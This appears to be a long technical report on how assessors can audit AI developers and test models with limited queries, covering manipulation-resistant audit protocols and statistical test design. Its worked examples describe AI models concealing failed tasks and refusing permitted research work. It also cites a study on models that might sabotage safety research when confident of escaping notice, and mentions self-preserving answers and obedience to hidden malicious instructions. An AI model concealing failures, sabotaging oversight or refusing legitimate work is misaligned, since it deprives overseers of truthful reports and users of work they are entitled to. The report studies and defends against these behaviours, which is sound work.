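A developer can also prepare its model's answers to an assessor. Most of the theory on this concerns fairness audits of models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. The auditor measures the gap in how often two groups receive favourable decisions. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 queries, split evenly between the groups, a company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers.

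The company might also change the model after the audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that it may switch to any model that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries, so that repeating them would reveal nothing. They ask how far apart the fairness gaps of two such models could be. If the company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, the answer is

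2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 2 queried)

With no queries, the gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of 2. After an audit of 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8. The range depends only on how many members of each group the auditor asked about, so no selection of queries can narrow it more than a random sample of the same size from each group.

The researchers then tested four families of models on three datasets. More flexible models generally left more room for manipulation. On two of the datasets, the most flexible models came close to the maximum, while simple linear models left little room on the larger datasets. The researchers hope such results will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access. But the theorem is about guarantees against a company that swaps models. An assessor looking for faults in a fixed model can still gain from choosing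 queries carefully.

An auditor who already knows some of the correct answers can compare them with the company's. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that this gives no protection if the company knows what the auditor expects, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. A private set of examples with known answers helps up to a point. In simulated audits using census records and photographs of celebrities, companies could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was to tell whether a person was smiling, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 5,000 shrank the gap a company could conceal towards zero. On harder tasks some of it remained, because honest models also make mistakes there and the auditor has to tolerate them. An assessor who keeps questions secret should therefore choose ones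 with a clear right answer.

The 2026 paper combines secrecy with commitment. The company first answers a large set of queries and sends the auditor a digest, a short code computed from the answers that would expose any later change. The auditor then reads a random sample of the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps a database's owner from seeing which entries someone reads. A company that wants to appear fair must therefore alter answers throughout the set, which makes it more likely to alter one whose true value the auditor already knows.

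The gain depends heavily on the data. On records used to predict reoffending, concealing half of the racial gap took 156 altered answers instead of 39. With 50 known answers, the auditor's chance of noticing the alterations rose from 68% to 90%. On a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the entries, that chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. The protocol also depends on a regulator who can impose it. Experiments are needed to find out whether deeper access to a language model helps assessors notice altered responses.

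### Putting the checks together

An assessor can follow the same order with a company's statements, without any cryptography beyond the digest. The company answers all the questions in writing, lists the records that support each answer, and hands over digests of those records. It may then correct its answers one last time without penalty, since some false claims are honest mistakes. The two sides draw the claims to check only after this, using dice or another device that both trust. The company opens the relevant records within a day, which gives its staff time to find the files but little time to prepare new ones.

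The assessor should also keep a few questions off the written list. If they know from a public bug report that a failure occurred on a certain date, they can ask for all incidents logged that month and check whether that failure is included. To avoid a dispute about scope, the assessor and the company can set the number and subjects of the unannounced questions in their agreement.

Some claims are worth checking by two independent routes, such as reading the sign-off records for a release and interviewing an engineer who worked on it, but the second check could have gone to another claim. Suppose one claim in ten is false and either route alone would expose a false claim 60% of the time. Checking two claims by one route each finds a false claim about 12% of the time, while checking one claim by both routes does so 8.4% of the time, so it is better to spread the effort. But suppose each source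 is convincing on its own and a lie is hard to spot until the assessor compares them, so that one route exposes it 10% of the time and both together 70%. Spreading the effort then finds a false claim 2% of the time and concentrating it 7%, so it is better to concentrate. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, a study of nuclear inspections, reaches a similar result for two countries. The inspector should concentrate on one country chosen at random if extra effort brings increasing returns, and cover both if returns diminish.

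None of this deters a developer that faces no consequences for refusing to open a record. The contract needs to give the assessor the right to publish which claims were drawn and which of those the developer declined to support. Otherwise, the developer could redact its refusals from the report. Developers sometimes have good reasons to refuse, such as a customer's privacy. They can name the affected claims before the draw, and the assessor can publish those claims as unverified.

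### What surprise costs

Assessors depend on the developer's staff to fix their access and explain unfamiliar systems. Staff who feel investigated may stop volunteering information, and checks also burden honest companies. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) divides treaty partners into those who will violate, those who will comply, and those whom the threat of detection can deter. It derives conditions under which it is best not to verify at all. An assessor with strong grounds to trust the developer on some topic could likewise skip checking its answers there and spend the time testing the model.

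Choosing claims at random with equal chances may also waste scarce checks on minor claims. The assessor can reduce this waste by giving claims with higher stakes a higher chance of being checked. Suppose the developer would gain 6 from one false claim and 1 from each of nine others. If every claim has a 20% chance of being checked, a penalty of 30 is needed to deter the large one. If the assessor instead checks the large claim 80% of the time and each of the others about 13% of the time, the average is still two checks, but a penalty of 7.5 is enough to deter all ten. The harm to the public may differ from the developer's gain, however, and the assessor should always check a claim that would decide the release by itself.

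The developer may object to the weights. Godinot and colleagues prefer uniform sampling partly because companies may find it easier to accept, whereas a tailored sample can look designed to produce a particular result. The two sides can agree on the weights before the developer answers any questions. The developer still won't know which claims will be selected, even if it knows the probabilities. But every claim needs some chance of selection, because the developer can safely misstate any claim that has none.

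A developer that takes part voluntarily can withdraw from the assessment, however well the assessor weights the questions. If the developer would lose 3 units by withdrawing, it will withdraw rather than accept a larger penalty, so a 20% chance of detection deters only false claims worth less than 0.6 units to it (20% of 3). A regulator with legal powers can increase the loss from withdrawing. An assessor without those powers can ask the developer to announce the assessment publicly before it begins, so that cancelling it would also attract attention.

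## What a small number of test runs can show

Many safety questions are about how a model behaves, and an assessor answers them by running it. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model conceals failed tasks, has a query budget of 300 runs, and finds that the model reports its failure every time. The assessor can conclude that concealment is uncommon in tasks like these, but how low a rate the results support depends on the number of runs and how much they varied.

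### No failures in 300 runs

Let p be the unknown chance that the model misbehaves in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest rate they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

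The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when the misbehavior rate p is small. After 300 runs without misbehavior, the upper bound on p is about 1%. A model that misbehaved at that rate would do so about 10,000 times in a million uses.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate | Chance of at least one failure in the test if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
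|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 | 3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | Nearly 100% |

Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs. By Kaur's calculation, ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean runs. If a long task with tools costs $5 to run, those runs would cost about $150,000, compared with $1,500 for 300 runs.

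Under the 5% convention, a model with a true failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound, a claim that would require a prior. Assessors who want more certainty can replace 0.05 in the exact formula with a smaller number. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early clinical research, describes this flexibility as an advantage over the rule of three. With 0.01, the bound for 300 clean runs is 1.5%.

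If one of the 300 runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises only to about 1.6%, but the assessor now knows that the model can behave this way. How much the assessor learns about the rate from either result depends on which rates are being compared. Kaur compares a rate of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 2,000, using 520 prompts. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77 after a clean result and 1.54 after a single failure, so neither result shifts the odds much. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on the same number of prompts gives a ratio of about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. Even a single failure then favours the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average.

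The bound covers only the failures that the assessor's grading catches. When a drug is reported to have had no serious adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a grader notices only half of all concealed failures, 300 apparently clean runs put the bound at 2% instead of 1%.

### Repeats and new scenarios

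A realistic failed task takes time to write, so an assessor with 300 runs might write 30 scenarios and run each ten times. The ten runs of one scenario tend to come out alike. The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures how alike. It is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios, so it is 0 if a repeat tells the assessor as much as a new scenario and 1 if every repeat gives the same result. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes the correction from Kish's 1965 work on surveys:

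design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per scenario. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 300 runs are then worth about 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5%. If the assessor had written 300 scenarios and run each once, it would be 1%.

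Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is only a rule of thumb. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from scenario to scenario, gives a bound of about 3.4% in this example. Both methods need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from clean runs because there are no failures to correlate. The assessor can use a value from an earlier model that sometimes failed, or count each scenario once, which gives a bound of 9.5% however strong the correlation is.

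Repeated runs are often correlated enough to provide much less information than the same number of independent runs. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, ran about 20 queries per prompt and found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 runs were worth 407 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items ten times each. The correlations on one benchmark ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More repeats would have added little, because the effective number of runs per item cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

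Readers cannot always make this correction from published results. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response (between 0.3% and 3.1%), but not how often a user would receive one.

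Repeated runs help show what a model does in one particular scenario. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and treated the majority result as correct. A single run matched that result 92.5% of the time, and three runs matched it 95% of the time. Repeats also help when nobody can write more scenarios, though with diminishing returns. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), asking every question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats cuts it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions would halve the variance.

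### Dividing runs between kinds of use

Suppose 90% of a model's work is office tasks, where it conceals 1% of its failures, and the other 10% is unsupervised coding, where it conceals 20%. The overall concealment rate is 2.9%. If the assessor draws 300 tasks at random, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the true rate) is 0.97 percentage points.

Stratified sampling does better. The assessor divides the tasks into groups, or strata, tests each separately, and weights each result by the group's share of use. *TS-Neyman* (2026) gives the classical rule for splitting a budget, Neyman allocation, in which the runs for each group are proportional to

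size of group × standard deviation within the group

For a yes-or-no result with rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In the example, coding gets 93 runs instead of 30, and the standard error falls to 0.75 points. Random sampling would need about 500 runs to match that. Without the weights, the assessor would wrongly report a rate of about 7%, because coding makes up 31% of the test runs but only 10% of use.

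The rule depends on standard deviations that aren't known before testing. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes running a few trials in each group to estimate the deviations, then using those estimates to allocate the remaining runs. This doesn't work for rare failures. If a group has five trials without a failure, its estimated deviation is zero, and the formula assigns it no more runs.

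Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, instead used a weaker model's uncertainty about each question to decide how many questions to grade from each group, and added a constant so that no group got too few. With 70 graded answers, their method had up to 28% less squared error than uniform sampling, and on average it saved 22.9% of the grading budget. They tested it on benchmarks with checkable answers, such as graduate-level science questions, where mistakes are far more common than dangerous behaviour is in a safety test.

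For a safety question, a simpler reason to stratify is that one group may matter more than the rest. If no run shows concealment, 30 coding runs put an upper bound of 9.5% on the rate of concealment in coding, and 93 lower it to 3.2%.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

An assessor can often tell whether a model is worse than the last one without knowing either model's rate precisely. The best design tests both models on the same scenarios. Suppose that, in 100 scenarios, both models conceal the failure in 20, only the new model does in 12, only the old model does in 3, and neither does in 65. The new model's rate is 32% and the old model's is 23%. If these rates had come from two separate sets of scenarios, they would be weak evidence of a difference, because by a standard test a gap this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

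McNemar's test uses the pairing by counting only the cases where the two systems differ, as *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains. If the models were equally prone to conceal failures, each of the 15 differing scenarios would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen only 3.5% of the time.

Pairing works because some scenarios are harder than others for both models, and the comparison removes that shared variation. For scores A and B on the same scenario,

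variance of the difference = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If the two variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Under Miller's formula, a paired test then needs about 730 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points 80% of the time if output probabilities give an exact score for each question, and about 3,600 if the assessor samples one answer per question. (Miller's own figure for the exact-score case is 969, because the paper uses a variance of 1/9 where its stated assumptions give 1/12.) An assessor with grey-box access to output probabilities can therefore avoid most of the runs, provided the model answers without reasoning first.

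When each scenario has several prompts, the scenario should remain the unit of comparison. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biosafety test with 24 core scenarios, calculates the difference between two models in each scenario and tests those 24 differences, without treating the prompts as independent.

Rare failures are much harder to compare. If the old model never failed, the new one has to fail in at least six scenarios before McNemar's two-sided test gives a p-value below 5%. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per model when the samples are separate. A comparison also doesn't show whether the old model was safe enough, and it requires the developer to keep that model available with the same tools and settings.

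### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model that answers a request safely once may still have a small chance of answering it harmfully on another run. Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested several open models on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced its most likely response. Over 10,000 sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

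In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures that a small test does not show. They do this by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour in question. Even if the behaviour never appears, they can calculate a version of this figure by choosing a specific harmful answer and using the model's output probabilities to find how likely the model is to write it.

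They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and look at the queries with the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect a straight line there:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries. Suppose the elicitation probability is above 0.0001% for 1 query in 100 and above 0.01% for 1 in 1,000. The line through these two points puts it above 0.2% for 1 query in 10,000 and above 1.7% for 1 in 100,000. A developer that expects 100,000 such queries should therefore expect the worst of them to elicit the behavior roughly once in 60 tries, although no query in the test came close to that rate.

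To check the method, the team generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries. The team also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. Those forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

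An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-hundred one, but not to certify that a rate is below a limit. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it does not cover users who adapt to what they see. It estimates the whole tail from ten high scores, and the team never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set.

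Access is the main obstacle for an outsider, because most of the experiments relied on output probabilities. When the team estimated elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling instead, they drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. At that rate, even their smallest test set, 100 queries, would take at least 10,000 runs.

With white-box access, importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. Angell and colleagues draw responses from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, and weight each response by how likely the original model is to produce it relative to the altered version. A harmful response that is 1,000 times likelier in the altered version counts as a thousandth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 for a given query from 500 samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for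 Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically shift their sampling towards partly written responses that seem likelier to end in the rare event.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested several of these estimators on small models. Some returned exactly zero for events that do happen, while others systematically overestimated. An estimate of zero may only mean that the search found nothing. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an assessor may prefer a method that errs on the high side for a catastrophic risk.

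### Questions that fit a few hundred runs

A small number of test runs is well suited to finding out whether a system ever behaves in a particular way, because one verified case answers the question. The assessor does not need a representative sample and can pick the scenarios most likely to provoke the behaviour. A small number of runs is less suited to showing that the behaviour never occurs. With 300 runs, the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once is 95% if it occurs in 1% of runs, but only 3% if it occurs in 1 in 10,000.

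A small number of runs can show whether a system's failure rate is above or below 10%. If 29 runs produce no failures, the assessor can rule out a rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. If 20 of 100 runs fail, the 95% interval is about 13% to 29%, which is entirely above 10%. A small number of runs can also show whether a model is worse than the last one, if failures are fairly common and both models can be tested on the same scenarios. These figures assume that the assessor fixed the number of runs in advance.

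No realistic number of runs can show that a catastrophic behaviour is absent. If one failure in a million uses would be unacceptable, the assessor needs about three million clean runs. Kaur puts the feasible maximum at 100,000 independent runs. For any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result from all of them would less than double the odds that the true rate is half that rate rather than the rate itself. Kaur concludes that for such risks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. An assessor with a few hundred runs could ask instead whether the model has the ability that the catastrophe would require.

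### Situations outside the sample

The bounds in this section apply only to situations like those the assessor sampled. A model that conceals every failure in tasks lasting several days, but none in shorter tasks, would show no concealment in any number of one-hour tasks. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with about 9,000 real user queries. On a measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and under 0.06 with the real queries. The real queries were mostly ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the test prompts resemble what malicious users write.

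A bound from one wording of a request may not hold for a slightly different one. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, the estimated chance of a harmful response sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. The bound is also an average over the sample, so it offers little protection against a user who searches for the worst case.

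*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found no case of models sabotaging safety research when it tested four of them, including GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI company. The paper cautions that the set of scenarios was limited and that a model might sabotage research only when confident of escaping notice. Two of the models also frequently refused to do the work. A run that ends in refusal gives the model no opportunity for covert sabotage, so it should not count as a clean run. If 100 of 300 runs ended in refusal, excluding them would raise the upper bound on the sabotage rate from 1% to 1.5%.

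An assessor should therefore publish the bound together with the population it covers, for example "below 1% in office tasks of up to an hour, in English, with file access and no internet". A developer that plans to sell the model for unsupervised coding can then see that the test did not cover that use.

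## Choosing each query in light of earlier answers

Ten yes-or-no questions can separate 1,024 hypotheses if each answer rules out half of those that remain, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Suppose a model stops following a safety instruction somewhere in the first 1,024 messages of a conversation. To find where, an assessor first tests whether the model still follows the instruction after message 512. If it does, they test next at message 768, and if it doesn't, at message 256. They can find the message in ten tests this way, whereas testing the messages in order could take 1,023.

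Real tests are rarely this reliable, because a model's answers vary from run to run. This search never returns to a half it has discarded, so every answer has to be right. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority answer raises that to 75%, but requires 30 runs.

Waiting for each answer also takes time. If a test takes six hours, ten tests in sequence take 60 hours. The assessor could instead run three tests at once, which cuts the range to a quarter of its size in each round. That takes 15 tests instead of ten but only 30 hours.

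### Ruling out models that do not fit

Most safety questions don't come with a list of hypotheses that a question can neatly halve. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, worked out what to do instead for a regulator auditing a company such as a lender. The regulator wants to know the gap in approval rates between two groups, to within a margin ε. It knows what family of models the company uses, but not which member of the family. The audit repeats three steps:

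1. Keep every model in the family that is consistent with the answers so far.
2. Find the largest and smallest gaps among these models. If they differ by no more than 2ε, stop and report the midpoint.
3. Otherwise, choose the applicant whose result would leave the fewest further queries in the worst case, submit that applicant to the company's model, and return to step 1.

The regulator can stop the audit before identifying the model. Suppose a lender approves everyone above an income cut-off. There are eight possible cut-offs, which would produce gaps of 1, 2, 2, 3, 9, 10, 10 and 11 percentage points, in that order. The lender's decision on one applicant with an income between the fourth and fifth cut-offs shows whether the gap is 1 to 3 points or 9 to 11. The regulator can then report 2 or 10 and be wrong by at most one point. Identifying the cut-off would take three applicants.

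Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case. Finding the best applicant to query usually takes too much computation, so they also give a practical randomised method that needs nearly as few queries. With random sampling, the number of queries grows with 1/ε², so halving the error margin ε quadruples it. For simple linear models under favourable conditions, an adaptive search needs a number of queries proportional to d log(1/ε), where d is the number of features, so halving the margin adds only a fixed number. This advantage depends on the family of possible models being narrow, and disappears if the family includes models that can fit any data.

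### Fewer queries to a language model

Nobody can list every language model consistent with a set of answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with surrogates, small models that imitate the one under audit. Its method, BAFA, estimates how much a system's accuracy at ranking texts differs between two groups. It measures accuracy by AUC, which for a hate-speech filter is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

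BAFA trains two surrogate models to reproduce the scores seen so far, within a tolerance. It pushes one towards the largest group gap that still fits those scores and the other towards the smallest, which gives upper and lower bounds on the gap. It then queries the system with the texts on which the surrogates disagree most, adds the new scores and trains again. The assessor needs only black-box access to the system, but must know the correct label and group for every text in the pool.

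The researchers audited a hate-speech classifier that they had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. They also audited GPT-4.1-mini on inferring people's occupations from short biographies. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 trials fell below a given margin.

| System and margin | Stratified sampling | Surrogates with stratified sampling | BAFA |
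|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Hate speech, 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| Biographies, 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| Biographies, 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

The largest reduction in queries, 41-fold, was on the artificially biased classifier. On the commercial model, the reduction was fivefold at the tight margin and less than twofold at the loose one. Much of the reduction came from the surrogates rather than from choosing queries adaptively. In the first row, the surrogates alone cut the number of queries 13-fold, and adaptive choice cut it by a further factor of three.

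The figures for stratified sampling are rough, with a 95% interval of 1,268 to 7,652 for the first. The gap in the biographies was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate with an error of 0.02 might not show whether there was a gap.

### Matching the difficulty to the model

An assessor measuring a model's ability can save queries by skipping questions that are far too easy or too hard for it. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, models the chance of a correct answer as

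1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information that a question provides about θ is a²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. A question that the model would answer correctly 99% of the time therefore provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as an equally discriminating one with even odds.

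Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated the difficulty and discrimination of benchmark questions from the results of 102 models. Their method selects the most informative question, updates the estimate of the model's ability from the answer, and repeats. They tested it on checkpoints of six other models by measuring how well a score on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The predicted rank was off by an average of 20.0 places with ten random questions and 10.1 with ten chosen adaptively. Fifty adaptive questions (8.8 places) did slightly better than 500 random ones (9.1).

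The method needs calibration data from models about as strong as the one being tested. It assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the 102 models could answer, so it cannot choose well among those questions when testing a stronger model. An assessor testing a developer's most capable model before release may face this problem.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the method to six safety benchmarks. They counted how many questions it needed to produce a ranking of ten models that had a 0.9 rank correlation with the full benchmark's ranking. The method reached that correlation on five of the six benchmarks.

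| Benchmark | Questions in total | Adaptive questions needed | Correlation from as many random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |

On HarmBench, random questions did as well as the adaptive method. On the sixth benchmark, SafetyBench, they did better, reaching 0.9 with about 556 questions when the adaptive method had not reached it after 3,000. The adaptive method's strong result on AIR-Bench owes a lot to repetition in the benchmark, since 38 random questions gave a correlation of 0.93.

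A ranking, like a comparison with a predecessor, does not show whether any of the models is safe enough to release. Spagliardi and colleagues also caution that safety may not be a single trait. A model may refuse harmful requests from users and still obey malicious instructions hidden in a document.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

An assessor who sees results as they arrive will want to stop once the answer looks clear, but stopping this way makes ordinary p-values invalid. If the assessor checks after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 5%, the false-alarm rate is about 19% instead of 5%. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

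The statistician Abraham Wald solved a version of this problem for factory inspections in the 1940s. His test multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive results and stops when the product rises to (1 − β)/α or falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and β is the acceptable rate of misses.

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model conceals 10% of its failed tasks or only 1%, and accepts a 5% error rate either way. The assessor updates a likelihood ratio after each run, starting from 1, and stops when it rises to 19 or falls to 1/19. Each concealment multiplies the ratio by 10, and each honest report multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Two concealments in the first 19 runs end the test in favour of 10%, and 31 honest reports in a row end it in favour of 1%. On average, the test takes about 40 runs if the true rate is 1% and about 24 if it is 10%.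 A test with a fixed number of runs would need 61.

Wald's test compares two specific rates and has to run until it reaches one of the thresholds. Anytime-valid tests remove both restrictions. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) explains them in terms of betting. The assessor starts with one unit and bets against a claim, for example that the model conceals at most 1% of its failures. With the multipliers above, the assessor's money grows tenfold after a concealment and shrinks by about 9% after an honest report. If the true rate is 1%, the assessor breaks even on average, because 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1. If the rate is lower, the assessor loses on average. Either way, the chance of reaching 20 units at any point is at most 1 in 20, so an assessor who rejects the claim at 20 units has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

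This holds no matter when the assessor checks the results or why they stop. They can end the test early if their access expires, or extend it if the developer grants another week. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) recommends such tests for systems that auditors monitor continuously, such as models used in healthcare.

Early stopping works best when the difference is large. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used a betting test to detect services that answer some requests with a model other than the one they advertise. The test took about 28 queries on average to detect a different-sized model from the same family, and about 68 to detect an unrelated one. It raised a false alarm on 0.45% of honest services, compared with 2.35% for Wald's test. When the substitute differed only in temperature, which controls how random its answers are, the test detected it less than 1% of the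 time within 200 queries.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) found the same pattern in classifiers that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The study tested whether the gap in favourable predictions between men and women exceeded five percentage points, using at most 4,000 queries. When the true gap was 17 points, the sequential test needed 191 queries on average and was right every time. When the gap was nine points, it needed 2,349 on average and was inconclusive in a quarter of the trials, while a fixed audit of 4,000 queries was always right.

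Pitsiorlas and colleagues also compared how often men and women who were in fact high earners received favourable predictions. The gap was 7.5 percentage points, and 80% of the trials were inconclusive. Because their hypotheses cover ranges of rates rather than two specific rates, they use Wald's thresholds only as working rules and claim no exact error guarantee.

When the test could use the classifiers' output probabilities, the average number of queries fell from 191 to 94 and from 2,349 to 2,157. With logits, the raw values from which a classifier computes its probabilities, the averages fell to 77 and 708. Those tests measure the gap in average probabilities or logits rather than the gap in decisions. Among high earners, neither probabilities nor logits consistently reduced the number of queries. An assessor who expects a result close to the limit should therefore plan for the full number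 of queries.

### Searching for a weak spot

Betting tests remain valid even if the assessor chooses what to test next based on earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* to look for a weak spot, which they define as any group of inputs that makes up at least, say, 5% of use and on which the system performs below a set minimum. At each step, the assessor picks a group they suspect, draws a case from it at random, and bets that the system will fail. If every group meets the minimum, no way of picking groups wins on average, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%. The draw must be random because an assessor who picked single inputs already known to fail would win every bet, even if every group met the minimum.

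Zhou and colleagues tried this on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. They set the minimum acceptable agreement at 83%. Their automated assessor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, although it was not given the categories. In a separate simulation with science questions, an assessor who already knew the weak spot could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 cases. Assessors who sampled evenly across subjects often missed it and passed the flawed system.

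Zhou and colleagues have the assessor state in advance how many cases they need to find a weak spot if there is one. A second betting test, which starts only after that many cases, can then pass the system by rejecting the assessor's claim to have found one. A pass shows that the search failed, which is evidence of a robust system only if the search was good enough to find a weak spot if there was one. An assessor can fail a system early, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at passing one before the stated number of cases.

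### Finding failures and estimating their rate

None of these search strategies estimates how often a system fails overall. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that finding an input that triggers a failure does not show how often that failure occurs. Directed search looks where failures are common, so the share of failures among its results overstates the overall rate.

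Suppose a pool holds 1,000 requests and the model fails on 20 of them, a rate of 2%. A search tool flags 100 requests as suspicious, and 15 of the 20 failures are among them. An assessor who spends 80 of 100 queries on flagged requests and 20 on the rest will find about 12 failures, which looks like a rate of 12%. To correct this, the assessor multiplies each result by

weight = 1 / (N × q)

where N is the size of the pool and q is the chance that a single draw selects that request. A flagged request gets a weight of 0.125 and any other request a weight of 4.5, which brings the expected estimate back to 2%. The formula assumes that the same request can come up twice. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) gives weights for draws without repetition, and *Active Testing* (2021) applies them to the evaluation of models. No weight can correct for requests that had no chance of selection.

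Reweighting removes the bias but can make the estimate less precise. In the example, a single failure among the unflagged requests adds 4.5 percentage points to the estimate. The standard error is about 1.5 points, slightly higher than the 1.4 points from 100 random queries. Splitting the queries evenly between flagged and unflagged requests reduces the standard error to 1.1 points, but the assessor then finds only about eight failures. The best split for finding failures therefore differs from the best split for measuring their rate, and the assessor has to choose between these goals before the search starts.

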